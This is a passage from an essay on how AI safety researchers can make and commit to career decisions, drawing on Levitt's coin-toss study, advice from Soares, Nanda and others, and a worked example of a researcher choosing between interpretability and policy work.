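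In a blunter reply, a commenter advised taking an option if it is clearly better. If two options are about the same, the commenter suggested following intuition or tossing a coin, then switching to the other option if the result provokes resistance. The commenter advised people who need more information to do a modest amount of research and then decide, because switching is often easier than people think. The commenter believed that people who rely heavily on logic care too much about getting the decision right.

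Another commenter agreed that many people overthink but thought the hardest decisions fell between these cases. One option may be safe and fairly useful, while the other could achieve more but is riskier and would disappoint somebody. The person deciding already has the facts, so research won't help. But the options differ in ways she cares about, and the commenter wouldn't be comfortable tossing a coin. They also said that choosing between two options too early can prevent people from thinking of a third that combines the advantages of both. 80,000 Hours also rejects tossing a coin, at least as a substitute for research.

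A reader of Matolcsi's essay cited the experiment in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016). On a website launched in January 2013, people who were struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. For most questions, heads meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and tails meant carrying on as before. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed the participants two and six months later. About 30 percent also named a friend or relative whom he could ask what they had done.

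People who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely than those who got tails to report having made the change two months later. For important decisions, such as quitting a job, going back to school or ending a relationship, the difference was 11 points. Since chance determined who got heads, Levitt could estimate how changing affected happiness by dividing one difference by another:

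effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, the estimated effect on happiness at six months was very large, about one standard deviation. At two months it was positive but not statistically significant. Minor decisions, such as dyeing one's hair, made no measurable difference. According to the abstract of the published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), people assigned by the coin toss to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

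There are reasons to be cautious about the size of that effect. Only about 11 in 100 people changed because of the coin, so the calculation multiplies the difference in happiness between the two groups, and any bias in it, by about nine. Levitt had six-month answers for only 2,874 of roughly 8,000 important decisions, partly because the experiment ended before some participants were due a second survey. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to respond, but he found no sign that this was especially true of happy people who got heads, which would have been the most damaging bias. The participants were all willing to consult a coin about a life decision, tended to be young, male and highly educated, and mostly came through media associated with his book *Freakonomics*.

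Even if the estimate is right, it isn't really evidence for tossing coins, because half the participants got tails and were told to carry on. If people who can't decide are too reluctant to change, as Levitt suspects, they would do better to change without tossing. He also left choices between two new options, such as two colleges, out of the happiness estimates, so the study is little help to someone choosing between two unfamiliar agendas. It applies best to someone like Matolcsi, who had doubted his job for months and was afraid to leave. Someone who has changed agendas every year could easily use it to justify another move she would regret.

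### Narrower targets

Some people keep doubting their work because its value depends on what everyone else does. In *Transforming AI Safety into a 'numbers go up' game*, Nottingham thinks this constant doubt makes it hard to build the momentum that good work requires. She suggests replacing the global question of whether the work helps overall with a clean target that a person can pursue without worrying too much about indirect effects. For example, someone might build tools that empower people instead of trying to prevent AI from disempowering them. She mentions Workshop Labs, which aims to fine-tune a model for every person, and Conduit, which is trying to build a device that turns thoughts into text.

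When she compares technical agendas, she now gives some weight to how little second-guessing they require, and interpretability does well by this measure. The idea comes from her own experience, and she does not claim that it leads to better research. She also notes that interpretability is feasible in academia without much computing power, and that she wants to be aware of such biases. She links to an essay that takes a different view.

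The target can leave out the part of the problem that matters. Researchers who developed RLHF could have spent years raising the share of answers that people preferred without settling whether the work made AI safer. Empowering individuals may fail similarly if the main danger comes from institutions handing over decisions that no individual controls.

A researcher can reduce this risk by working through the global question once, choosing a target that follows from her answer, and giving the target an expiry date. Nanda suggests writing down goals on three levels: the overall aim of a project over months, the aim of the current part over weeks, and a concrete outcome for the next few days. On an ordinary day she needs to think only about the lowest level, but the other two are still written down.

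### Starting with a bad plan

In *Dive in*, Soares argues that people find good things to do by acting on whatever concrete plan they have. He imagines two high school students who want to change the world. One has an elaborate plan to become president of the United Nations. The other correctly says the plan will never work and waits for something better. Soares would still bet on the first student, because she will meet people, run into obstacles and have dozens of chances to discover that her plan is bad.

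A researcher following this advice writes a very concrete plan, the best she can think of, then starts carrying it out and replaces it as she learns. One plan Soares mentions is to read the AI papers from all the subfields and work out how to align the first artificial general intelligence. If reading isn't enough, the person might apprentice under as many researchers as possible. The advice could be very useful to someone who has written a dozen vision documents or who theorises without testing anything.

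Soares's main evidence is GiveWell. Its founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, began by evaluating charities for global poverty and health, and the experience, connections and credibility they gained led to a much larger grantmaking project. In 2006 a critic could have told them, perhaps rightly, that there were better ways to do good, but Soares doesn't think this would have helped. The example may reflect survivorship bias, since people who dived in and learned nothing are rarely cited. Soares also admits that he has no great answer to where people should dive in, and that he didn't stick with most of the things he tried.

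Acting on a bad plan is safer when failure would be visible and the harm small. The aspiring UN president will find out fairly soon if nobody promotes her. But the organiser of a training programme that mostly supplies engineers to companies racing to build more powerful AI may see only full classes and grateful students, and miss the harm. Nanda similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people should accept opportunities they aren't sure will go well, so long as the downside is pretty low.

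### Working with someone who has committed

A researcher can also gain some commitment by joining a project that a colleague has already decided to finish and agreeing with the colleague on when to discuss doubts about it. Cotra's experience of writing with a co-author at METR is the best evidence that this helps. It should help most with churn, because leaving would let the colleague down and she would have to explain her reasons aloud.

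For the same reason, she may stay too long. Two people who each continue for the other's sake may both privately think the project is hopeless. They could avoid this by writing down separately, before each review, whether they would start the project today, and then comparing answers.

### Six months between interpretability and policy

Suppose a researcher has spent a year on interpretability and wonders whether to move into policy. She has 26 weeks to decide and uses three of these rules: a weekly record of her estimates, a fixed trial, and a limited slot for strategy with named events. For the first seven weeks, she spends half her time exploring and records how likely she thinks each option is to be best for her.

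| Week | Interpretability | Policy | Neither | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | First guess |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 | A policy researcher tells her that few colleagues understand models |
| 3 | 55 | 35 | 10 | A mentor offers her an interpretability project |
| 4 | 46 | 45 | 9 | She drafts a short policy memo and enjoys it |
| 5 | 45 | 46 | 9 | She talks to two more people in each field |
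| 6 | 46 | 45 | 9 | She reads the best critique of each option |
| 7 | 45 | 46 | 9 | A former policy researcher explains why he left |

In each of the last three weeks she did something that could have changed her mind, and the figures moved by a single point. She therefore stops exploring, although her top choice has changed every week since the fourth. The options are close enough that she could toss a coin, but she chooses the policy institute because it can take her for 18 weeks starting now, while the interpretability mentor is happy to wait until summer.

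Before she starts, she writes down that she will have succeeded if an official or adviser uses her work or asks for more of it. She also lists three events that would make her reconsider the choice: the institute loses its funding, the government drops the bill she is working on, or she concludes that her advice would do harm. She spends half an hour every Friday planning the next week's work, and doesn't use that time to compare careers.

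In week 12, a former colleague publishes an exciting interpretability result, and she feels a strong pull to go back. But she had expected the field to keep progressing, so the news wouldn't have changed her choice in week 7. She notes it for the end of the trial. In week 15, the government drops the bill. This is on her list, so she takes two days to reconsider. A regulator is about to consult on the same question and most of her draft still applies, so she carries on.

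She evaluates the trial in week 26. The regulator's staff have asked her for a second memo, and she likes the work more than she expected. She decides to stay for a year, then review the choice. If nobody had used her first memo and she had dreaded every meeting, she could have returned to interpretability with a much better reason than she had in January. She has spent about 24 of her 130 working days deciding, which is a lot for a six-month project but fairly little for a choice that may shape several years.

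All three rules allowed her to act when she was less than 50 percent sure. They conflicted once the trial began, because recording her numbers every week would have meant evaluating the trial while it was still running, so she stopped recording them in week 7. If she had continued, she might have written 65 percent for interpretability in week 12 and left. The named events also conflicted with the promise to finish the trial, and she had to decide beforehand which took priority. She gave priority to the events, but used the two days only to ask whether the trial was still worth finishing.

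Other rules would have led her to different decisions. Levitt's result favours policy, because moving to policy was the change, while what she would lose by starting over favours staying in interpretability. If she had worked in the two-week sprints recommended to interpretability newcomers, she would have judged the policy work before anyone had read any of it.

### When the obstacle is anxiety

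An anxious researcher can follow all of these rules and still not decide. If she is afraid of choosing wrongly, each rule adds another choice she could get wrong. She may spend Sunday evening wondering whether a figure should be 46 or 48, or whether a piece of news belongs on her list of events.

Lewis doesn't claim that his rule would cure this. A nervous passenger may know that the drive to the airport was more dangerous than the flight and still check the wings whenever the plane shakes. He thinks arguments can help a little, as they do in cognitive behavioural therapy, which partly consists of people arguing themselves out of their fears. But he thinks understanding that more deliberation is pointless is less than half of what it takes to stop.

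He often argues that people overestimate how bad and how permanent a wrong choice would be. Several people in his year at medical school lost interest in medicine, some after several years, and others failed the course. They moved to other degrees or careers, and it almost never ruined their lives. He thinks most of the career dilemmas people bring him have lower stakes than that. He doesn't say this to everyone, though, because some decisions really are damaging and hard to undo, and telling a frightened person otherwise would be both bad advice and untrustworthy therapy.

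He also points out that someone who never misses a flight is spending too much time at airports. Much work on reducing AI risk will probably make no difference, and a researcher can accept this and still find it painful.

For people who struggle to commit, 80,000 Hours suggests listing what might go wrong, how they could prevent it, how they would cope if it happened, and what they lose by delaying. This may work better than estimating probabilities again because it deals directly with the feared outcome. A researcher afraid of leaving her job might discover that the worst likely result is four months of job searching, and that she has savings for six. If she is still too frightened to act after making the list, she probably needs help with the anxiety, from a friend or a professional, more than another decision rule.
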